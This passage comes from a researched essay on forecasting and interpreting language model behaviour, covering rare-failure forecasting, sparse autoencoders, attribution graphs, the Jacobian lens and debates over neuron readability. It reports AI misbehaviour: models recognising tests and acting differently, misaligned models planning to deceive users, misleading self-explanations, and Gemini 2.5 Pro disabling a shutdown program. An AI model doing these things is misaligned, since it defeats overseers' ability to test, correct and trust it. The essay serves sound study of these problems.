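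The survey is good evidence that specialists missed one important effect. But Evans calls it "a little survey", and researchers are most likely to run one when they already know that their result is strange. To measure how well experts predict the effects of fine-tuning in general, someone would have to ask them about a series of planned experiments, including those that turn out as expected.

Better theory may improve these predictions. Li and colleagues later used the model's activations before fine-tuning to predict which prompts would draw harmful answers, but the effect was already known by then. Chance also limits prediction, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Evans says that training the same model on the same data several times produces different amounts of misalignment.

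### Asking the model itself

A model might predict its own behaviour better than outsiders can. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder, Evans and colleagues asked models to predict features of answers they hadn't yet given, such as the second letter of a reply. They fine-tuned both Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same records of Llama's behaviour. On new questions, Llama predicted itself correctly about 48% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly about 32% of the time. GPT-4o is the stronger model, so it should have done at least as well if the records were all that mattered.

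This advantage may not show much self-knowledge. The same weights produce the prediction and the answer, so the model may begin to compute the answer and report on it. AXRP's *Owain Evans on LLM Psychology* (2025) discusses whether the experiment tests introspection or something else. The method also failed on more complex tasks, and when only a single letter has to be predicted, it is easier to run the model and look at its output.

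Self-reports would be more useful for general habits that a few test runs might miss. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to prefer risky options in gambles. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking, although no training example had included such a description. A model's stated opinions are a less reliable guide to its behaviour, as Jose and Stastny's experiment on attitudes to cheating showed.

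Models can also explain an answer, and a good explanation should help someone predict the model's answers to related questions. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. In 2023, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested whether models' answers to such follow-up questions matched what readers had inferred from the explanations. The answers often didn't match, and the explanations that people found most plausible were no more useful for predicting answers than the rest.

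Newer models' explanations are more useful for predicting their behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested 18 models on questions about health, business and ethics, and found that reading a model's explanation made predictions of its answers to related questions noticeably more accurate. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by a different, stronger model. But between 5% and 15% of a model's own explanations were badly misleading, depending on the model, and a reader can't easily tell which.

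A model's chain of thought can also help people predict its behaviour. Evans considers it useful at present for detecting misaligned models, because they often, though not always, write down a plan to deceive the user. Models are getting better at reasoning without writing anything down, but Evans is somewhat reassured that they still seem poor at choosing which thoughts to leave out.

In autumn 2023 the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. One question was whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, meaning that the system correctly explains its internal decision-making in a way people can understand. Only about 20% thought this more likely than not. They answered before companies sold models that write out long chains of thought. The question also sets a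 higher standard than prediction does, because an explanation can leave out most of the internal process and still help a reader guess the model's next answer.

### Extrapolating to rare failures

The 3/n bound treats every passed test alike, however close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test by measuring how close it came. For every request, they estimate the probability p that the model would produce the unwanted output each time it received that request. When the unwanted output is one exact sentence, they can calculate p by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to the sentence's tokens, so measuring a one-in-a-billion chance takes one run instead of billions.

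Most of the danger lies in the few requests with the highest p, and a larger crowd of users will send worse requests than any in the test. To forecast how much worse, Jones and colleagues convert each p to a score:

score = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the statistics engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century, suggests that the highest scores should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

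Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of drawing harmful instructions and the worst of 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a factor of 1.5. A straight line in the scores means that it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase:

| Requests | Chance of failure for the worst request |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
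| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

A developer who sent each of the 1,000 test requests once would almost certainly have seen no failure. The forecast is that by 100,000 requests, someone will probably have found wording that produces a failure once in 60 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, including tests with only 100 requests, they came that close 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of a thousand or more, although the probabilities involved were very small. The method's forecasts were too low, which is the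 more dangerous mistake, 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores were too low 72% of the time.

In a more realistic version of the test, any reply containing a key piece of dangerous information counted as a failure. This required at least 100 sampled replies per request. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would get such a reply more than half the time.

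This goes well beyond the single-token outputs that Wu and Hilton studied. But the forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many requests as the tests, because checking a forecast about a billion requests would mean running them all. Like the 3/n bound, the method assumes that users' requests resemble those in the test, so it doesn't cover attackers who keep changing their wording.

### Right once and right every time

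Even common, harmless failures can make a model hard to rely on. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered between 96% and 98% correctly. When a family counted only if the model was consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants, the average fell to 85.8%.

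Some of that drop comes from multiplying probabilities. If a model is right 97% of the time and its failures are independent, it gets four answers in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴) and sixteen in a row about 61% of the time. The chance of completing an automated job without an error falls in the same way as the number of steps grows.

Users can work around failures if they know where to expect them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so someone who uses a model only for text can expect fewer surprises. Within a family of questions, though, the variants look equally easy to a person, and users can't tell from a question that the model will fail it.

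The exam makes models look less reliable than they would on easy questions chosen at random. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if a failure would seem absurd from such a capable system. They were looking for the mistakes that Vafa and colleagues' participants failed to foresee. The exam shows that the best models of late 2026 still make such mistakes, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary user will encounter one.

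### When a model recognises the test

All these forecasts assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use, but a model that can tell the two apart may behave differently. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

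Recognition does no harm if the model behaves equally well either way. If it behaves well because it has recognised a test, that test reveals nothing about its behaviour elsewhere. Suppose this happens in a fraction r of tests. Only (1 − r)n of the n tests are then informative, and the upper bound on the failure rate in use becomes

3 / ((1 − r)n)

If r is 90%, a clean record on 10,000 tests is no stronger evidence than one on 1,000, and the bound rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. If the model recognises every test, there is no bound, and running more of the same tests doesn't help. The developer usually doesn't know r, because a well-behaved model and one that recognises tests both produce a clean record.

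Jones and colleagues' method is also vulnerable, because p may be low when the model recognises a test but much higher in use. They suggest building tests from past users' requests, which the model should find harder to recognise as tests, and continuing to measure p after release. Measuring p after release avoids the problem only if the model doesn't learn to recognise the monitoring too.

### People are opaque too

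People can't read each other's neurons, but they predict each other well enough to run hospitals and airlines. In an article for Warwick Business School, the behavioural scientist Nick Chater and the mathematician Simon Myers argue that we could come to trust AI in much the same way as we trust people. We ask people for reasons, put hypothetical cases to them, point out contradictions and check whether their answers stay consistent over time. On this view, being unable to follow a network's inner workings is a less serious problem than it first appears.

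Chater and Myers themselves raise the obvious objection that people share a kind of brain, an evolutionary history and the experience of having a body, so each has a fair idea of what another is likely to want or know. A model's account of its reasons, by contrast, may have no reliable connection with the computation behind its answer. Chater and Myers answer that people often invent their accounts afterwards too, and that we cope by testing what people tell us instead of simply believing it.

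That answers the point about reasons better than the point about likeness. We can learn a great deal about a person from a few answers because we know which abilities go together in people. An accountant who understands marginal rates can also add up, but Llama-2 understood marginal rates and couldn't add up, which misled participants who judged it as they would a person. Someone questioning a model has to check many more abilities separately.

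Models are easier to test than job applicants in one way, because a researcher can copy a model, ask it the same question 10,000 times without it remembering earlier attempts, and read off the probability of an answer it didn't give. Jones and colleagues' forecasts depend on this. It helps less with a danger that Chater and Myers concede at the end of their argument, that a capable system might pass every check while actively trying to deceive its questioners.

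## How researchers read a network, and how much they recover

Even when a model gives deceptive answers, its developer can record every activation it computes to produce them. The activations are unlabelled, so researchers have to work out what they represent before using them as evidence.

### Three features in two numbers

The obvious unit to study first is the single neuron. In networks that recognise images, some neurons respond to only one thing, such as a curve or a dog's snout. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that such neurons seem rare in large language models, where a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers concluded that the neuron is the wrong unit to study, though the company Goodfire disputed this in 2026.

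The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Suppose a network has to store three features, A, B and C, in only two numbers. It can give each feature its own direction, 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To store an input, the network adds up the directions of the active features. To read a feature back, it multiplies the stored numbers by that feature's direction, adds the products, and applies a ReLU, which turns negative results into zero.

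| Active features | Stored numbers | Read back as A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a single active feature exactly, because the ReLU removes the −0.5 that would otherwise appear for the other two. If two features are active, it recovers each at half strength, and if all three are active, they cancel out. Overlap is therefore useful only if features are rarely active together. If each is active in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together in only about 3 of every 10,000 inputs.

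The first of the two numbers rises for A and falls for both B and C, and the second rises for B and falls for C. Neither stands for anything by itself, so someone who watched just one would find it confusing, even though the network stores all three features in an orderly way.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on a similar task, in which the network had to store five features in two numbers. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, it stored more than two by letting them overlap. A version without the ReLU never did this. The experiment shows that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks.

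### Pulling the features apart

If the hypothesis is right, researchers have to recover the directions from activations in which the features are already mixed. The best-known tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, which OpenAI used to study emergent misalignment. It turns the activations h into a much longer list of feature strengths a, and then tries to rebuild h from the list:

a = ReLU(Wₑh + b)

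h′ = W_d a

The columns of W_d are the feature directions, each with length 1. Training adjusts both tables of weights to reduce

|h − h′|² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, which pushes the autoencoder to represent each input with few features. Without the penalty, it could rebuild the activations from a large, meaningless mixture of features. Researchers choose λ, and no value is obviously correct.

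The penalty also makes features appear weaker than they are. Suppose the autoencoder has the right direction for a feature whose true strength is 1. The loss (1 − a)² + λa is smallest when the estimated strength a is 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the estimate is 0.9.

A worse distortion affects features that occur together. Every text about penguins is also about birds, so ideally both a "bird" and a "penguin" feature would be active, each with strength 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. If the two directions are at right angles, a single feature pointing halfway between them can rebuild the same activations with a strength of √2, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore tends to produce a "penguin" feature that includes the bird part, and a "bird" feature that is inactive on penguins. Researchers call this effect "feature absorption". Anyone who relied on the "bird" feature to find texts about birds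 would unknowingly miss those about penguins.

Researchers still have to label the features, usually by having a language model read passages in which a feature is active and write a short description. A model then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on other passages, and the description is scored by how well the predictions match the feature's actual activity. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that features from autoencoders scored higher than the alternatives tested. Scores were significantly lower when the test used only random passages than when it included those where the feature was most active. A label that describes a feature's strongest activity well may therefore describe its weaker activity badly.

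### Tracing a rhyme

A list of features doesn't explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method called attribution graphs for tracing the steps in between.

In each layer of a transformer, attention moves information between tokens and a block of neurons processes it at each token. The researchers train a relative of the sparse autoencoder to imitate these blocks, again by minimizing a reconstruction error and a penalty on activity. They then replace the neurons with its features to get a "replacement model" that is easier to read.

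The replacement is a rough copy. For a small 18-layer model, the best version chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. (The test left out tokens that the original got wrong or was more than 80% sure of.) To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add correction terms that make up the difference exactly. Nobody can interpret these corrections, but their size shows how much the explanation leaves out. The researchers also copy the original's attention patterns and hold them fixed. After that, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

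influence = activity of the first feature × strength of the connection

The graph consists of these influences. Even a short prompt can produce millions of them, so a program keeps only the most important. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the amount of behaviour the graph explains by a fifth. Hundreds of nodes usually remain, and researchers sort these into groups by hand.

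In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the time Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. In one test, they gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

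The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the finding on the original. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit". The same change at any other token had no effect. They also inserted the features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended with that word 70% of the time. This is strong evidence that Claude was planning ahead in these cases. But the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They can't tell whether Claude wrote the others without planning or the features failed to capture its plan.

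Another example shows that a model's own account of its reasoning can mislead. To add 36 and 59, Claude used two paths at once. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums separately.

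Anthropic's researchers estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it reveals only a small fraction of the mechanism. The published examples are the successes. Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph can show what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. The researchers also report that understanding a graph took a few hours of human effort for prompts of only tens of words, while a modern model's chain of thought can run to thousands.

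For safety, the most important limitation is that finding nothing wrong is only weak evidence that a model is safe. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss the computation that matters.

### Words the model hasn't written

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced a quicker tool, the Jacobian lens, which translates the activations in the middle of a network into a short list of words.

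At the last layer of a transformer, a fixed table of weights, W, turns the activations into a score for every token. An older tool, the logit lens, applies this table directly to earlier layers. That works badly far from the end, because earlier layers may represent the same idea in a different direction. The Jacobian lens corrects for this. For each layer, the researchers measure how a tiny change in the activations there would change the last layer's activations, both at the same token and at later ones. They average these slopes over 1,000 passages of text to get a table J. The lens then gives

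scores = W · J · h

with a rescaling step before W is applied to the result. The words with the highest scores are those that the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to write now or later.

The researchers prompted the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the lens at the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. To check that the model was using it, they swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction and left the rest of the activations unchanged. The answer changed from 8 to 6.

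They repeated this kind of swap on 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step. The answer changed to match the new intermediate in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, typically by about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model did compute the animal first. If the "ant" direction had worked only because it contained a bit of "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

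The lens reveals only part of what a model computes. In its basic form, it can identify only ideas that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. The directions it reads never accounted for more than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

Some computations also bypass the representations that the lens reads. In one experiment, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in those representations while the model read a question about a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model could also break lines at the right width without any number appearing in the lens, though numbers did appear when the researchers asked for the count. The researchers conclude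 that the lens shows what a model reasons with deliberately and misses much of what it does automatically. It might therefore miss a bad habit that training has made automatic.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* is a public review that Anthropic requested. The reviewer and two colleagues reproduced several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using only 25 passages to build the lens. The reviewer found the swapping experiments compelling and considers the lens clearly useful for suggesting what a model might be thinking, but less useful for confirming it. A commenter then used the lens to detect when a model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746 and a simple method based on word counts scored 0.690, a gap smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance.

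The J-lens correction doesn't always improve on the logit lens. *J-Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This may be because GPT-2, which dates from 2019, is far smaller than the Claude models.

In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. They had noticed that slopes measured at some tokens are very noisy and distort the average. The new method sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a separate table of slopes for each cluster, and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, it mostly discards the clusters that produce poor results. It also computes the slopes more robustly and filters out words that appear for no good reason. In their tests, the J++ lens found the intermediate steps of a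 model's reasoning more reliably than the original. They describe the work as preliminary, and it doesn't change what the lens can read in principle.

### Convincing labels on random networks

People and the language models that label features are good at finding patterns, so a good test is to apply the same tools to a network that has learned nothing.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the open Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. In many settings, features from the random and trained networks got similar label scores, and the autoencoders reconstructed both networks' activations about equally well.

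A random network still produces similar activations whenever the same word appears, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active on "Paris" and a labeller can describe it correctly. But that description reveals nothing the network learned. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found features the network computes with. They recommend routinely running the comparison with a random network and measuring how abstract the features are.

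Another test uses artificial activations that researchers build from features they chose, so they know which features should be recovered. According to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of the four designs tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a design has found the true features.

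These results most weaken claims supported only by labels. The rhyme and spider experiments provide stronger evidence, because the researchers changed the activations and the original model's output changed as predicted. That test could not succeed on a random network, which has no rhyming or arithmetic to change.

### A simpler tool does better

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing sparse autoencoders on a practical task, which was to detect whether a user wants help with something harmful from the activations of a Gemma model with 9 billion weights. They trained detectors on about 4,000 requests, some disguised with jailbreaks, and tested them on other requests with different jailbreaks. The test also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

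The competitor was a linear probe, one of the simplest tools available. It is a weighted sum of the activations,

score = w · h + b

with weights set by training on labelled examples. The researchers had expected the autoencoder to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. One using about 20 features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on unfamiliar requests than one trained on the original activations. The autoencoder had apparently discarded information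 needed for detection.

Smith and colleagues don't know why. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe combines many other concepts, or the concept may exist and the autoencoder failed to find it. The autoencoder was still useful for revealing differences in formatting between the harmful and harmless examples, such as brackets at the end, which the probe might have learned to detect if the researchers hadn't removed them.

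The team gave this research lower priority. AxBench, described earlier, had already found that autoencoder features were much worse than prompting for steering a model, and other groups had disappointing results on similar tasks.

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the good and bad results are compatible. If researchers already know what they are looking for, they can collect labelled examples and train a probe, which will usually do better than an autoencoder. An autoencoder is more useful when nobody knows what to look for. OpenAI's discovery of the "toxic persona" feature and DeepMind's discovery of the brackets both fit this account.

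### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025 DeepMind's team went further, announcing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would work on specific safety problems with whatever method worked. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, writes that they were disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, their own and others'. Most existing techniques also struggle with large models acting as agents and writing long chains of thought, the behaviour that now matters most.

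The team blames part of the slow progress on how it measured success. It had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, mainly by reducing the reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. But nobody knew how small the error had to be, or what reducing it would make possible. The team now wants each project to have a "proxy task", a concrete test on today's models whose result would show real progress, such as finding a goal that other researchers hid in a model. It recommends trying the simplest methods first.

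One of its examples used no interpretability tools. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems on a computer and had been told that it would be shut down before finishing. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown program, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's chain of thought and found that the model was confused about which of two conflicting instructions took priority. Once they stated that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

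A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects to the retreat, arguing that the most important discoveries in science have come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance what their work would be good for. The post concedes that some researchers should keep following their curiosity, but argues that too many already do, because they enjoy it. The team also doesn't rule out that full reverse-engineering will eventually succeed. It changed plans based on a judgement about which work will produce useful results in the next few years, so the change doesn't show that networks are impossible to understand.

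### Whether the parts can explain the whole

Hendrycks and Hiscott do think the problem is fundamental. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a reply to Amodei's hope for an "MRI for AI", they argue that years of effort have failed because researchers wrongly assume they can explain a large network by finding out what its parts do.

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that large networks are complex systems, like the weather or the human mind. The behaviour of such a system comes from very many weak interactions, so it can't be divided neatly among the parts. Meteorologists don't forecast storms by following molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. A model may also take up a terabyte, and a faithful account of it may not compress into anything a person could understand. Reading a terabyte would take about 2,700 years at a megabyte, or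 one long book, a day. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather work from the top down, starting with patterns across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty and studying how these relate to behaviour.

The attribution graphs give this argument some support. Lindsey and colleagues say their most consistent finding is "massive complexity", even for simple prompts, and that their account almost always leaves out part of the mechanism.

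In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook agree that explaining each piece of a network separately doesn't show how the whole works. But they think the life sciences have a better strategy, in which researchers coordinate several methods to work out how a system is organised. Biologists can explain how a heart pumps blood without following every molecule in it, because the heart has intermediate parts such as valves and chambers. Whether trained networks have similar intermediate parts is an empirical question. The "rabbit" features suggest that they sometimes do, although researchers' methods worked on only a quarter of prompts.

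A partial explanation may also be enough. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people get by if they combine it with other methods. This is reasonable if the gaps are random, because a model that plans a deception over many steps would probably reveal it in at least one of them. It is less reassuring if the gaps are systematic, as when the Jacobian lens missed the counting of line widths every time, because watching for longer wouldn't have helped.

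Much of the disagreement is about what an explanation is for. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is strong against the hope of certifying a network as safe by understanding all of it, but weaker against using a tool to find leads that researchers then check by experiment, which is roughly what DeepMind's team now does. The linear probe that beat the autoencoder is also close to the approach Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, since it detects one pattern across all the activations without explaining where the pattern comes from.

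### Networks built to be readable

All these methods try to explain a network after training. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has long argued that people should instead use models that are readable from the start for important decisions. She made this case in a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, "Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead".

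She argues that a separate explanation can't be completely faithful. If it matched the model in every case, it would be an equally good model, and nobody would need the original. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a person facing a judge can't tell which group they are in. Anthropic's replacement model has this problem to a much greater degree, since it agreed with the small original only half the time on the harder tokens, so the researchers check each finding against the original.

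Rudin also denies that a readable model must be less accurate. Her best-known example is a rule for predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. The rule was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use. She thinks this is because a data set usually allows many models with nearly the same accuracy, and a large enough group of them is likely to include a simple one.

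The evidence for this is good when the inputs are already meaningful, such as age and number of offences. With images or text, the inputs are pixels or tokens, and most of the network's work is turning these into something meaningful. Nobody has found a short set of rules that writes English as well as a language model.

In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI measured how much capability a language model loses when it is moved in that direction. It trained models similar to GPT-2 but forced the great majority of their weights to be exactly zero. In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, so two layers of 1,000 neurons have a million connections. If each neuron keeps only 30 connections, 30,000 remain and the other 97% of the weights are zero. A neuron with so few connections is less able to take part in many unrelated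 tasks.

The researchers then chose simple tasks and, for each one, removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its ability to do the task. The circuits that remained are small but may not be the smallest possible, because finding the smallest circuit is intractable in general, as Adolfi and colleagues showed. One task was to close quoted text in the programming language Python, where the closing quotation mark must be single or double to match the opening one.

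The remaining circuit was small enough to describe in full. Two neurons in an early layer produce two signals, one indicating that there is a quotation mark and the other indicating which kind. In a later layer, an attention component uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where the model writes the matching mark. The circuit still did the task when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they removed only the circuit.

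This is a far more complete explanation than an attribution graph, which relies on a replacement model, unexplained corrections and fixed attention. But the behaviour is much simpler than writing a couplet. For slightly harder tasks, such as tracking what kind of data a variable holds, the researchers could only partly explain the circuits.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compares circuits in sparse models with those in ordinary models that predict text about equally well. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. At a fixed model size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. So making a network of a given size more readable also made it less capable, as Dean Ball's conjecture about understandable networks would suggest.

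When the researchers made the network wider but kept the number of non-zero weights the same, its predictions improved and its circuits became simpler. A developer can therefore avoid some of the loss of ability that the constraint causes by building a larger network, which has more possible places for the same number of connections.

Chips are built to multiply full tables of numbers, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that sparse training needs substantially more computation than ordinary training. Of the four meanings of "useful", the wider network keeps its ability but becomes more expensive and slower. The review adds that it is still hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Olmo 3 has hundreds of times as many, so the results don't yet show what a readable model of commercial quality would cost, or whether anyone could build one.

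OpenAI suggests two ways around the heavy computation that sparse models require. One is to find more efficient methods of training them. The other is to extract sparse circuits from existing ordinary models. The researchers have started on this by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. If the translation is accurate, researchers could study a behaviour in the sparse model while customers use the faster, ordinary one. Rudin's objection would then apply again, because the readable model would be a copy that might differ from the one in use.

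## The 2026 dispute over whether neurons are readable

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who works at the AI startup Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in ordinary networks are already readable. If so, nobody would need to train networks with sparse connections to make neurons readable. Cammarata calls the 26,000-word essay a working hypothesis.

Cammarata had helped to establish the view that most individual neurons are not readable. In 2023, at OpenAI, he started a project that used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model. The project found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. In the same year, Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Many researchers blamed superposition and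 turned to sparse autoencoders. Cammarata now thinks they misread the evidence and that researchers can study a network's own neurons directly.

### A cat, a car and a V shape

The most famous evidence was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata re-examined the images and the neuron's connections, and concluded that it detects a sharp V shape that opens outwards. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) reports that fox faces and rising flames also activate it and that rounded shapes suppress it.

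The earlier mistake came partly from the tools. Researchers used to study a neuron by having a program generate the image that activated it most strongly. According to 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, InceptionV1's training pictures included so many cats and dogs that the program tended to add whiskers and fur, so people mistook the neuron for an animal detector.

Cammarata also withdraws an example that he and Chris Olah published in 2020, in which the network seemed to store a car feature across several dog neurons for later neurons to read. He now reports that nothing reads that combination. The "dog" neurons respond to things that face the camera and look the same on both sides, as many cars do. He knows of no other published circuit that works the way he and Olah thought this one did.

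People can find something in common in almost any set of pictures, so a new label is weak evidence by itself. The V-shape account has stronger support because it also correctly predicts which pictures suppress the neuron.

The retrained image model is stronger evidence. Cammarata found almost no readable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. He then trained a network with a modern design, ConvNeXt, on the same data and at about the same size, and found 99% to 100% of its last-layer neurons easy to interpret. One difference is that the modern design lets information bypass a layer, whereas each layer of the old one had to pass on everything later layers needed. He thinks this overloaded the late layers. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and found that a neuron that responds to many kinds of car in a small version is replaced in a large one by separate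 neurons for particular kinds.

The comparison shows that neither the size of InceptionV1 nor its data made its clutter inevitable. The comparison is less informative about language models, because the last layer of an image classifier comes just before a list of object names, which probably favours neurons that match things people can name.

### Branches instead of a tangle

Cammarata's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new responses from its existing ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last responses would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

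An obvious objection is that a few steps of association can connect almost anything. 雷峰网 gives an example that links yellow flowers to broccoli through dogs in a field. Researchers can test the idea only by watching a neuron during training to see whether each response grows out of an earlier one. Cammarata has watched neurons develop and says the pattern has held everywhere he has looked.

He also tried to force unrelated concepts into the same neurons by cutting one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. The ten neurons stayed readable and came to represent broader concepts. One of them, for curves and rings, replaced ten separate detectors for curves at different angles.

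This test is weaker evidence against the superposition hypothesis than it seems. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features overlapped only when they were rarely active. Curves appear in most photographs, so both theories predict that a constrained layer will keep a few broad curve detectors. Constraining a layer that represents rare features would be a better test.

### Ninety per cent of poles

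Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that about 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. The neurons of InceptionV1 end in a ReLU, so their activations are never negative. In the Qwen models, a neuron multiplies two sums:

activation = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

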